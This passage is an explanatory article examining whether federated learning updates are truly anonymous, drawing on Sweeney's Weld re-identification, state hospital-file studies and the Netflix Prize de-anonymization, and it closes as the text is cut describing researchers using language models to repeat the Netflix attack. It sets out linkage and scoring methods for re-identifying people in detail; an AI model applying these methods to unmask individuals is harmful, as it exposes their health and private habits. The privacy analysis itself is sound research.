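# Are federated learning updates anonymous? What the re-identification of de-identified datasets predicts

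## Federated learning and the claim that its updates are anonymous

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held in many places, without copying the data to a central store. Engineers call the devices or institutions that hold the data clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates to improve the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed the method and coined its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. What people type and photograph is excellent training data, but it includes passwords and other private material that few people would want on someone else's computer. Hospitals have since used the method to train models on patient records that they cannot easily pool.

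People who build federated learning systems often describe the updates as anonymous, or use words that a patient would take to mean the same. Data are anonymous only if nobody could attribute them to a particular person by means reasonably likely to be used. De-identified data meet a lower standard, which requires only that names and other direct identifiers be removed, and what remains may still identify someone.

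### One round of training

A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input (the last few words typed) into an output (a guess at the next word). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the guesses are. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The computer therefore moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. It usually does this for a few examples at a time, called a batch, and then moves on to the next batch.

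Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, repeats this round:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights, w.
2. Each chosen client k splits its data into batches and works through them, perhaps several times over. After each batch it replaces w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient on that batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
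3. The client ends with weights of its own, w_k. It returns these or the difference Δ_k = w_k − w. The two come to the same thing, since the server knows w.
4. The server averages the differences, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples n_k, and adds the result to the old weights: w_new = w + Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k, where n is the total number of examples in the round.

If a client takes a single step on all its data, its update is Δ_k = −ηg, and anyone who knows η can calculate the gradient g exactly. With more steps, the update is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. In both cases, the update is the output of a known calculation on the client's data, starting from weights the server supplied.

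A federated learning update looks like noise. In their largest experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model with 4,950,544 weights on ten million public posts from a social network. They treated each author as a client, which gave more than 500,000 clients, and 200 took part in each round. No client had more than 5,000 words, so each update contained roughly a thousand numbers, or more, for every word of the client's text. Nobody could interpret such a list by eye, which probably explains some of people's confidence that updates are anonymous.

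*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of federation, cross-device and cross-silo. A typical cross-device federation has between a million and ten billion phones or other devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. A device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the system does not address devices by individual identifiers. A cross-silo federation has 2 to 100 clients, usually organisations such as hospitals. The server identifies each client by name, and each may take part in every round.

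A phone usually belongs to one person, so working out which phone sent an update identifies that person. In a federation of hospitals, the sender is already known. The people at risk are the patients in its records, and an attacker has to use the update to identify one of them.

### Four claims that sound like one

In the founding paper, McMahan and colleagues open their privacy passage with re-identification. They warn that even an "anonymized" dataset "can still put user privacy at risk via joins with ...", citing Latanya Sweeney's work on how a few demographic facts can identify a person, and offer federated learning as a contrast. The comparison between updates and de-identified records therefore dates from the method's beginning, and its inventors expected it to favour federated learning. The passage makes three claims: the data stay on users' devices, an update contains less information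 than the data, and updates can be sent without the sender's name. These are narrower than a claim that updates are anonymous, which the passage does not make. A fourth claim, that the server need only see a sum of the updates, became prominent with Google's public announcement a year later.

The first claim is the one patients and phone owners hear most. In *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) announced that Google was testing the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and wrote, "All the training data remains on your device". Google's help page, *Learn how Gboard gets better*, tells users that the method "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google", though it "will send what it learns", and that the setting is on by default. For hospitals, the National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* describes researchers sharing "only model updates, not patient data".

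Federated learning keeps raw data on users' devices by design, which matters because there is no central store of it for a thief or a careless employee to get at. But this only describes where the original data is kept. Researchers traced de-identified hospital records and film ratings to individuals even though the organisations that released them had kept the originals. To establish that federated learning updates are anonymous, someone would have to show that the updates themselves cannot be traced back to a person.

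The Cancer AI Alliance joins four American cancer centers, which together hold records of over a million patients. When it launched its platform in October 2025, Dana-Farber, one of the four, described federated learning as "a machine learning method that preserves anonymity of individual data". The trade outlet HIT Consultant (2025) shortened this to "a machine learning method that preserves anonymity". In support, the announcement says that models travel to each center and a summary of what they learn comes back, while clinical data stay behind the firewall. This explains where the data stay and a little about what is shared, but it doesn't establish that the summaries are anonymous.

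The alliance's centers add another layer of protection by de-identifying their records before training on them. Someone who recovered a whole record from an update would find no name on it, but Sweeney also started with records that had no names and was still able to re-identify a patient.

The data processing inequality supports the second claim, that an update contains less information than the data. This theorem states that a calculation on data cannot add information about the data's source. If P is any fact about a person, D the data on that person's phone and U the update computed from them, then I(P; U) ≤ I(P; D), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. McMahan and colleagues add that updates will generally contain much less information than the raw data, and Avent and colleagues agree.

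The inequality only guarantees that an update contains no more information than the raw data, so an update that preserved every word would satisfy it. Singling out one phone among ten billion takes about 33 bits of information, roughly what a computer commonly uses to store one weight, and an update can have millions of weights. An update therefore has room for an identity, though it may not contain one. Knowing that it contains less information than the raw data is not reassuring until someone has shown how much less.

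McMahan and colleagues saw this and gave an example in a footnote. In a model that scores a message by adding up one weight for each word in it, the gradient entry for "biopsy" is the model's error on the message multiplied by the number of times "biopsy" occurs. The entry is zero if the phone's owner never typed the word and almost certainly nonzero if they did, so the update amounts to a list of the words typed. They write that a sum of many gradients from a denser model is a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

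Hospitals make a simpler version of the second claim. Fred Hutch (2026), the coordinating center of the same alliance, says that federated learning allows collaboration "without compromising patient privacy" and compares it with medical publishing, where doctors report results and leave out details that could identify a patient. The analogy is only partly fair, because doctors choose a few figures for a journal article and check them before publication, whereas no person inspects the adjustments in an update ("millions of them", according to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025)) for identifying detail. According to the same article, the platform should be particularly useful for rare cancers, which have only a few patients at each center. Those patients have the fewest others with whom they could be confused.

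The third claim is that updates need not carry labels that identify their senders. The server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so McMahan and colleagues suggested sending them without identifying metadata, through a trusted third party or a network such as Tor, which hides where messages come from. *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning*, by Orekondy, Oh and colleagues, describes how designers have tried to keep updates anonymous. A phone joins under a label shared by its whole population, so it need not log in as a user. Where possible, software removes personal identifiers from the training data. A shuffler, an intermediary between phones and server, can then remove internet addresses and routing details and mix up the order of the updates, so that their timing doesn't reveal who sent them. People then assume that the server receives what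 the paper calls "minimal non-identifiable information".

Of the four claims, the third is the most like crossing out the names on a hospital file. Avent and colleagues define secure shuffling as preventing the server from linking a message to its sender "beyond the information contained in the message itself". The claim would therefore amount to anonymity only if the contents of an update did not identify the sender, and shuffling does not change those contents. The claim hardly applies to a federation of four hospitals whose names are known.

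McMahan and Ramage promised in 2017 that the server would immediately average each update with others and store none of them individually, "all while ensuring privacy". This was a promise about how Google would handle updates it could read, since secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total to the server, was not yet in production. By May 2026 Google was making a much stronger claim. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, present a system that "provably guarantees" that "only anonymized, aggregated insights about a population can be obtained by Google". The system collects statistics on how well safety features work on Android phones and does not train models, but the same reasoning about sums applies. They expect researchers to keep finding leaks in the hardware, and the cryptography is there partly to protect individual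 data if the hardware fails. The system also adds random noise to the total. Noise or some other protection is needed because a sum is anonymous only if nobody can work out from it what one person contributed, which depends on how many others contributed and what the attacker knows about them.

Google's researchers are more guarded in their technical papers than the cancer centers are in their announcements. Avent and colleagues, many of them at Google, found "no formal guarantee of privacy" in the basic method. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) separates data minimization (collecting little, and combining it early) from anonymization, and its entry on anonymization in the practice of 2017 to 2020 begins "No formal anonymization". The paper adds that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues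 (2024) also say in *Confidential Federated Computations* that basic systems need not include any anonymization mechanism.

Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every language model in production in Google's Gboard that learns from user data now combines federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. These models have replaced all those that relied on federated learning alone. This strongly suggests that Google judged the four claims insufficient, even together.

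### Anonymous to whom?

Whether an update is anonymous depends on who can examine it, and whoever controls the server has the best view. Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues consider an operator who can store and study everything that arrives but cannot install new code. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider this the main real-world concern because it covers leaks that occur when everyone behaves correctly. A malicious server is a stronger adversary because it can tamper with the training to make clients reveal more.

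Another client sees less. It never receives anyone else's update, but it does receive the shared weights in each round it joins. A hospital that joins every round can subtract one version from the next to get the combined change. An outsider may have only the finished model, but Avent and colleagues note that a company may install that model on hundreds of millions of devices. Someone with partial control of one device can query the model, and someone with full control can read its weights. Neither removing names from updates nor hiding everything except their sum stops these people, because they work from the model, which is built from the sums, and not from individual updates.

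### The parts of a linkage attack

A linkage attack tries to identify the people described in released data by matching the data with auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker already knows about a person from elsewhere. Orekondy and colleagues cite the hospital and film-rating cases as forerunners of their own attack on federated learning. How well those cases predict the risk in federated learning depends on whether each of the five parts of a linkage attack has a working counterpart there.

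1. Released data. Something has to reach the attacker. In the old cases it was a file of records. In federated learning it may be a single update, a sum of updates or the final model, depending on who the attacker is.
2. Distinctiveness. The released data must differ enough from person to person. A birth date combined with a postcode does this in a hospital file. Orekondy and colleagues look for it in habit: one person photographs cars and another photographs food, and the difference may carry over into what their phones send.
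3. Auxiliary information. The attacker needs facts about named people that overlap with the release. Sweeney had a voter list. A company that runs a federation might have a user's older data, or posts that the user has made public.
4. A matching rule. Two tables with the same columns need only a comparison of entries. An update and a photo album have no columns in common, so the attacker must first convert one into the form of the other, for instance by training the model on the album and comparing the change in weights.
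5. Confirmation. The attacker needs some reason to believe that the best match is the right one. Researchers who test an attack know the true answer and can count their successes. A real attacker cannot, and a rule that always picks the closest candidate will name somebody even when the right person is not on the list.

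## How Sweeney linked hospital records to names

The Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts buys health insurance for the state's employees. In the mid-1990s it held records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. The commission believed the records were anonymous without names, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Each record still had the patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

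Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It came on two diskettes and had the same three fields, next to the names and addresses of 54,805 voters. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes linking the two files by what database programmers call a join:

1. Take a hospital record and read off its birth date, sex and ZIP code.
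2. Find every voter with the same three values.
3. If there is exactly one, copy that voter's name and address onto the record, which already lists diagnoses, procedures and medications.

The join can also start with a named voter and look for that person's hospital record. Sweeney looked for the record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, who lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those men in his ZIP code. According to Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code was also unique in the medical data, so it matched him to a single record.

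### How many people are unique

A simple count shows why this was likely to work. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, notes that Cambridge had five ZIP codes and that the voters' birth dates ranged over about 100 years. That gives 365 × 100 × 2 × 5 = 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. Picture each combination as a cell. If every voter were equally likely to land in any cell, the chance that none of the other 54,804 shared a given voter's cell would be

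(1 − 1/365,000)^54,804 ≈ e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86.

About 86% of voters would then be alone in their cells.

Real voters are not evenly spread. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, counted how many people on the Cambridge voter list were unique. By birth date alone, 12% were unique, compared with the 22% an even spread would produce. The share was 29% rather than 47% for birth date and sex, and 69% rather than 74% for birth date and ZIP code. Cambridge has many students, who are close in age and live near one another, so more people share these details than an even spread would produce.

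Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and ZIP code probably made 87% of the US population unique in 1990, or 216 million of 248 million people. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, so the choice of census does not explain the gap. Golle did not have the details of Sweeney's method and could only speculate that the gap was partly due to the 1990 tables, which gave only coarse age data by ZIP code.

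The two counting rules probably explain much of it. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a group had no more people than combinations, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, none of them. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 people of that age, so none of them counted, though all of them would have if there had been 286 fewer. Yet if 4,380 people were distributed at random among 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves, because many would share one by chance.

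Golle calculated the expected number of people who share their ZIP code, sex and date of birth with no one else. If n people of the same sex and age live in a ZIP code, and births are spread evenly over the year, the expected share with a unique birthday is (364/365)^(n−1), which is 76% when n is 100 and 6% when n is 1,000. Golle's 63% is a better estimate than Sweeney's earlier 87%, which Sweeney later gave as "at most 87 percent" in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*. A rough calculation in American Scientist (2014) also gives 87%, but only by spreading the population evenly over ZIP codes and birth dates.

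Even if the figure is 63%, most Americans are unique by their sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Much of this depends on knowing the exact date, since Golle found that only 0.2% were unique by sex, ZIP code and year of birth.

### Unique on the list or unique in the city

These estimates concern whole populations, but Sweeney had only a list of voters. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones objected that being the only match on the list did not make Weld the only match in Cambridge. He estimated that about 99,000 people lived in the city at the time, so the list covered only 55% of them. It left out children and about 35% of adults. The hospital record might have belonged to an unlisted man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census found 174 men aged fifty in that ZIP code. Using Golle's formula, Barth-Jones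 put the chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday at 62%, or 66% if there were 150 such men.

On this account, the identification depended on news reports. Weld had collapsed at a college graduation on 18 May 1996, in front of television cameras. Newspapers named the hospital and reported the tests and the diagnosis of influenza, so anyone with the hospital record could check it against the coverage. Barth-Jones concluded that the voter list was neither necessary nor sufficient for the identification.

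The objection is sound in principle, but the 62% figure is too low because it counts all the other fifty-year-old men as possible matches, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If 35% of the other fifty-year-old men were missing from the list, the same share as for adults across the city, about 60 were unlisted. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday was about 85%.

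Another man with Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code would cast doubt on the match only if the record could have belonged to that man. The commission insured state employees, including Governor Weld. If Weld was in the file and only one record in it matched those details, that record was his (barring errors in the data), however many men in Cambridge shared them. Statisticians distinguish between uniqueness in a sample, such as the commission's file, and uniqueness in the population. Uniqueness in the sample is enough for an attacker who knows that the target is in it. An attacker who starts with an unidentified record needs uniqueness in the population, or a register complete enough to rule out everyone else. Barth-Jones grants that Weld's record was probably in the file but fairly argues that an attacker would seldom know as much about an ordinary patient.

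When the writer Andrew Oram put the criticism to Sweeney, she replied that she had not needed to know anything about Weld's hospital stay, because the three fields are unique for most Americans. Oram (2012), in *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, also quotes Khaled El Emam, a researcher who runs a de-identification company, complaining that nobody ever fully documented the attack. Sweeney is right that the join uses no medical facts, but a combination that is unique for most people may not have been unique for Weld. A year later, she and two colleagues produced stronger evidence by using the same three fields to correctly name the people behind a significant number of public profiles in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their genetic data.

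The US health department also treated a figure for the voter list as a figure for the whole city. In 1997 Sweeney found that the combination of birth date and full nine-digit postal code was unique for 97% of the people on the list. Barth-Jones points out that two years later the department cited this as showing that 97% of the individuals in Cambridge whose data appeared in such a database could be identified "with certainty".

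An attacker without a complete register can sometimes still estimate how likely a match is to be unique in the population. Massive Science's *Your anonymized data might not be as anonymous as you thought* describes a statistical model that makes this estimate. Its developers calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. With that many attributes, gaps in the register give little protection, because a person missing from it is unlikely to share all of them with the person matched.

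### From a governor to ordinary patients

Sweeney's later work in Washington State avoided the problem of the incomplete register by using a file of virtually every hospitalization there in 2011, which the state sold for $50. The file held 648,384 records, each with 88 fields and no name. Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for stories about people in hospital, most of them victims of road accidents or assaults. After she excluded patients treated in other states, 81 people remained.

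The stories usually gave a name, an age, a home town and the reason for the hospital stay, and often the hospital. Sweeney looked up each person's birth date and ZIP codes in commercial public records. The birth date was useful because the hospital file gave ages in months. The file also gave the month of discharge and length of stay, which she used to work out a one-month window for admission. She translated the incident into diagnosis codes (those for motor vehicle accidents begin with E81 or E82). A program then looked for records that matched on every available field. If it found none, it tried again without one or two of the fields, and it accepted a match only when a single record fitted.

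The program matched 35 of the 81 people (43%) to one record each. Another 21 matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 records mentioned matters such as venereal disease or drug dependency, though most of the ten were for road accidents.

Sweeney writes in her summary that an independent party verified all the matches. According to the detailed results, however, a reporter chose 14 of the 35 people to telephone, reached eight, and confirmed that all eight matches were correct. This is good evidence that the method works, but not proof that it never fails. If seven of the 35 matches had been wrong, eight chosen at random would still all have been correct about one time in eight.

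The 43% rate also applies to people about whom the attacker already knew a great deal, so it does not mean that a stranger could identify 43% of Washington's patients. But an employer, relative or neighbour often knows as much as a newspaper prints, and also knows that the person was in hospital and is therefore almost certainly in the file.

In 2018 Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, tried the method on files from Maine and Vermont that were less detailed than Washington's, which gave ages in months. Maine's file covered 105,808 hospital admissions and gave age in years, home town and the quarter of the year. Vermont's covered 268,984 emergency visits and gave only age groups and groups of ZIP codes. The researchers first matched on these fields plus sex and hospital, then read the candidate records to check whether the diagnoses and other details fitted the news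 story.

They reported unique matches for 69 of 244 people in Maine (28%) and 16 of 47 in Vermont (34%), though the Maine matches in their step-by-step account add up to only 61. They did not contact any patients and assumed their matches were as reliable as the ones in Washington.

In Maine, 47 people matched exactly one record on the basic fields, but only 26 of those records fitted the other details in the news story. Many of the other 21 people had probably gone to hospital without being admitted, so they had no record in the file and the single match belonged to somebody else. Barth-Jones warned about this mistake, which the researchers could catch here because they had the diagnoses to check against.

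Vermont grouped ages and ZIP codes, which left only 1.7% of its records unique on the basic fields, compared with 54% of Maine's. Vermont's match rate was still higher than Maine's, though with 47 people the difference could be chance. Yoo and colleagues suggest that people in the news were more likely to appear in a file of all emergency visits than in a file of admissions. Their injuries then distinguished them from other patients in the file.

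The researchers also stripped both files down to the de-identification standard in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and still matched 8 of the 244 people in Maine and 5 of the 47 in Vermont. Barth-Jones cites a more reassuring test from 2011, in which a team working for the US health department tried to identify about 15,000 patients in records that met the same standard. The team bought commercial data on named people, and the hospitals confirmed only two of its matches. Sweeney objects that this test merely repeated the Weld join on records designed to resist it. The results are compatible, because the 2011 team was trying to name anyone it could from demographic data, whereas Yoo and colleagues were looking for particular people whose injuries they had read about. A low match rate with one kind of auxiliary information is weak evidence of the risk from another.

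### k-anonymity and its blind spot

Sweeney's remedy was to blur the quasi-identifiers, the fields that single people out in combination, until nobody is alone. A release is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. Here are four invented patients from Sweeney's own examples, with the column for race left out:

| Original birth date, sex and ZIP code | Released version | Medical problem |
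|---|---|---|
| 20 September 1965, male, 02141 | 1965, male, 0214* | shortness of breath |
| 14 February 1965, male, 02141 | 1965, male, 0214* | chest pain |
| 23 October 1965, female, 02138 | 1965, female, 0213* | hypertension |
| 24 August 1965, female, 02138 | 1965, female, 0213* | hypertension |

All four patients are unique in the original. In the released version each combination occurs twice, so k = 2, and a voter list can no longer narrow a record down to fewer than two people. The publisher can check this without a register of the population, because if two patients in the file share a combination, at least two people in the population do too. An incomplete voter list might still show only one of them, but the attacker would find two matching records and couldn't tell which belonged to that person.

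Blurred records can still reveal a diagnosis. A neighbour who knows that one of the two women is in the file cannot tell which row is hers, but learns that she has hypertension, because both rows list it. Blurring also makes the data less accurate, and Barth-Jones warns that it can distort the statistical relationships that medical researchers want the data for.

A more serious difficulty is that the publisher must decide in advance which fields are quasi-identifiers. Sweeney assumes that the data holder can identify the fields that may also appear in outside sources. But if the first man's neighbour saw an ambulance take him away struggling for breath, the medical problem becomes a quasi-identifier too, and his row is unique again. In the state hospital studies, news stories provided this kind of information. Sweeney acknowledges that a data holder "cannot always know what each recipient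 of the data knows", and suggests contracts and policies to address this.

Repeated releases can also weaken anonymity. Sweeney gives an example of two 2-anonymous tables about the same patients that blur different fields. An attacker who matches their rows by medical problem can recover enough detail to make some patients unique again. She proposes basing each new release on the previous one, or treating everything already published as outside information. Clients in federated learning may send updates about the same people round after round, which makes those people harder to protect than people in a single published table.

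### What decides the risk

These cases suggest three questions about any release. The first is whether it shares fields with outside sources, and how precise those fields are. Full birth dates did the most to narrow the possible matches in Cambridge, and diagnoses did the most in Vermont. The second is whether an outside source attaches names to those fields, as a voter list or a newspaper does. The third is whether the target is known to be in the release, or the outside source includes everyone else who might fit, since either would make a match convincing.

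Federated learning appears to do well on the first test, because an update has no column for birth date or ZIP code. It can do worse on coverage. When a group of cancer centers announces that it is training a model on its patients' records, anyone who knows that a patient was treated at one of them has good reason to think the patient's record is included.

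## How Netflix subscribers were found from a few film ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 film ratings that 480,189 subscribers had entered between December 1999 and December 2005. The file had no birth dates or ZIP codes, and Netflix had replaced each subscriber's name with a number. Each subscriber's record listed the films they had rated, the stars they gave (one to five) and the dates of the ratings. Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict what customers would like. More than 50,000 contestants received the data, according to The Register's *Netflix cancels recommendation contest over privacy* (2010).

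Netflix said on the contest's web page that the data included no customer information that should stay private, and gave four reasons. It said it had removed everything that identified customers, so that "all that remains are ratings and dates", had released less than a tenth of its data, and had altered some of what it released. It also said that customers who recognised their own ratings would learn nothing new. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested these reasons. The last one doesn't address the attacker they considered, who knows a few of somebody else's ratings and wants to see the rest.

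### Sparsity

Sweeney matched records on three fields that an outside register also listed for nearly every adult. A single film rating usually can't identify a subscriber, because hundreds of subscribers gave the same rating to all but the rarest films. Combinations of films are more distinctive, because each subscriber rates a tiny fraction of the catalogue and hardly any two rate the same films. Narayanan and Shmatikov call such data sparse.

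The researchers measure the similarity of two records as the number of films on which they agree, divided by the number of films that appear in either. If one person rated 40 films and another rated 60, and they share ten films and agree on all ten, their similarity is 10/90, or about 0.11. A dataset is sparse if few of its records have a similarity above a chosen threshold with any other record. Most Netflix subscribers had no similarity above 0.5 with any other subscriber, even when the researchers ignored stars and dates and compared only the lists of films.

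Rarely rated films contribute most to identifying a subscriber. In the file, 93% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the 100 most rated, and 80% had rated at least ten outside the 500 most rated.

Because the ratings are sparse, an attacker does not need a fixed set of quasi-identifiers. Any film the attacker knows a subscriber rated can help identify that subscriber, and different attackers may know about different films. To make the file k-anonymous, Netflix would have had to blur the entries for nearly every film, which would have ruined the data for the contest.

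### Scoring every record

An exact join would fail at the first misremembered date. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore gave every record a score and looked for one that stood out:

1. The attacker lists the films that the target is known to have rated, with approximate stars and dates.
2. For each record in the file, the program checks every film on the list. A film earns up to one point for its rating and up to one for its date. An exact match earns the full point, and the points shrink as the gap grows: a rating one star off earns 0.51, and a date 14 days off earns 0.63. A film missing from the record earns nothing.
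3. The program multiplies each film's points by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so that rare films count for more, and adds up the results.
4. It compares the best score with the second best. If the lead is less than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, it reports no match. Otherwise it returns the best record.

The paper's formula lacks the minus signs and absolute values that step 2 requires. As printed, it would give a higher score to a record whose dates were much too early.

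Suppose an attacker knows three films that a colleague rated: a blockbuster with 100,000 raters, a comedy with 10,000 and a documentary with 100. With logarithms to base 10, their weights are 1/5, 1/4 and 1/2. (Another base would rescale every score equally and leave the outcome unchanged.) Here are three invented records:

| Record | Blockbuster (weight 0.20) | Comedy (weight 0.25) | Documentary (weight 0.50) | Score |
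|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one star and 3 days off: 0.28 | same rating, 3 days off: 0.48 | same rating, 3 days off: 0.95 | 1.71 |
| B | same rating and day: 0.40 | same rating and day: 0.50 | not rated: 0 | 0.90 |
| C | same rating, 3 days off: 0.38 | not rated: 0 | two stars and 15 days off: 0.44 | 0.82 |

Record A leads by 0.81. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.40, so the lead is 2.0 standard deviations and the program accepts A. Record B fits the two popular films perfectly but scores lower because the documentary has more weight than the two combined.

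If the attacker had not known about the documentary, B would have scored highest, with 0.90 against 0.76 for A. But B's lead would have been only 0.6 standard deviations, so the program would have reported no match instead of naming the wrong person.

The program's ability to report no match matters because of Netflix's second reason, that it had released only a sample. About one subscriber in eight was in the file, so an attacker's target would usually be absent. Narayanan and Shmatikov took facts from a randomly chosen record, ran the program, then deleted the record and ran it again. With high probability, the program found the record the first time and reported no match the second. Sampling therefore gave little protection to the subscribers in the file.

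### How many facts an attacker needs

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a bound that holds for any dataset, sparse or not. It concerns a simpler program, which keeps every record that agrees closely with all of the attacker's facts and picks one of these at random. Their Theorem 1 requires the attacker to know at least

m ≥ (log N − log ε) / (−log(1 − δ))

randomly selected facts about the target, where N is the number of records. With probability at least 1 − ε, the program then returns a record whose similarity to the target's is at least 1 − ε − δ. Here ε is an error probability (it also sets how inexact each fact may be). It has nothing to do with the privacy parameter of differential privacy, which is also written ε. The other parameter, δ, sets how far the returned record may differ from the target's and still count as a success.

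The proof defines a false match as a record whose similarity to the target is below that level. A false match agrees with the target on a randomly chosen fact with probability less than 1 − δ, so it agrees on all m facts with probability at most (1 − δ)^m. There are at most N false matches, so the probability that any of them agrees on all m facts is at most N(1 − δ)^m. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for m gives the formula.

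For the Netflix file, with N = 480,189, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives (13.08 + 3.00)/0.693 = 23.2 using natural logarithms, so 24 facts are enough in the worst case. Including more people would add little protection, because the number of facts needed grows only with the logarithm of N. The same calculation gives 27 facts for all four million people who subscribed at the end of 2005, and 38 for a file on eight billion people.

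The theorem guarantees only that the program returns a record similar to the target's, which may belong to someone else. With these settings, the similarity could be as low as 0.45. A second theorem gives a stronger result for sparse data. If at most a fraction ε of the records have a neighbour that similar, the program returns the target's own record with probability at least 1 − ε.

In experiments on the Netflix file, an attacker who knew eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could uniquely match 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates to within three days were enough. For the remaining 32%, the attacker needed only about three more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Even without dates, an attacker who knew eight films outside the top 500, six of them correctly, could single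 out 84% of subscribers.

The bound is much higher because δ = 0.5 allows for each fact ruling out only half of the wrong records. In the real file, a film with an approximate rating date rules out nearly all of them.

To get the 99% figure, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's facts from the released records and added errors. The figure therefore measures how distinctive the records are to someone who already has such facts, not how often an outsider could get them. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought a chat with a colleague about films might reveal enough, particularly if it included some outside the 100 most rated.

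The researchers also checked Netflix's claim that it had altered the data. Some acquaintances shared their rating histories from the Netflix website, and the researchers found two of these people in the file. At most one of the first person's 306 ratings had changed, and at most five of the second's 229. So few changes would hardly affect a program that tolerates two wrong facts in eight. Netflix could have altered more ratings, but heavy changes would have spoiled the patterns that contestants were trying to learn.

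### Two matches without an answer key

Narayanan and Shmatikov ran a test with outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. They used only a few dozen IMDb users because the site's terms restrict automated collection. Two of them strongly matched a Netflix record. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second best for one user and 15 for the other. The first match was based mainly on ratings and the second mainly on dates.

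The researchers could not confirm that the two records belonged to those users. They call the test a proof of concept and say it does not show what percentage of IMDb users an attacker could find.

The two matches are probably right. A lead of 28 standard deviations can't be converted into a probability of error, because the scores need not follow a bell curve, but the other users' results provide better evidence. Nearly all of them had leads of no more than 2. If coincidences often produced leads of 15, more of these users should have had leads between 2 and 15. Some of them may have passed the threshold of 1.5 used in the simulations, so the researchers were wise to rely only on much stronger matches here.

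A correct match would reveal every rating the user had entered privately on Netflix. For one of the two users, these included ratings of political documentaries, films about Jesus and two works with gay themes, from which the researchers guessed the user's politics and religion. An employer or a relative could act on such guesses even if they were wrong.

### The cancelled second contest

Narayanan and Shmatikov published their first draft two weeks after Netflix released the data, as they recall in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010). They assumed that Netflix would ask customers for permission or protect them better next time. In 2009 Netflix announced a second contest. The Federal Trade Commission then asked how it might affect customers' privacy, and a law firm sued, according to the company's own notice, *Netflix Prize Update* (Hunt, 2010).

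The privacy association IAPP (2010) reports that the plaintiff was a closeted lesbian mother who said Netflix had violated her privacy by releasing insufficiently anonymized data. Techdirt's *Netflix Cancels Plans For New Netflix Prize* (2010) adds that the problem was especially troubling for Netflix because of the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on video records. Netflix cancelled the contest and settled the suit in March 2010, so the court never ruled on whether the ratings identified anyone.

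The cancellation did not protect the people in the first file, because thousands of contestants already had it. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has linked a subscriber's record to a name, that subscriber cannot safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym in the future, because the old record would reveal who is behind it.

### Language models as attackers

The Netflix attack required data already arranged in columns and two researchers who could design a scoring rule. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made both less necessary.

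In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They drew three samples of 1,000 subscribers from the original file. For each subscriber, they copied two to eight ratings, shifted about half of them by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. They told the models in plain English to compare films, ratings and dates, and let them write and run code, but gave them no scoring formula.

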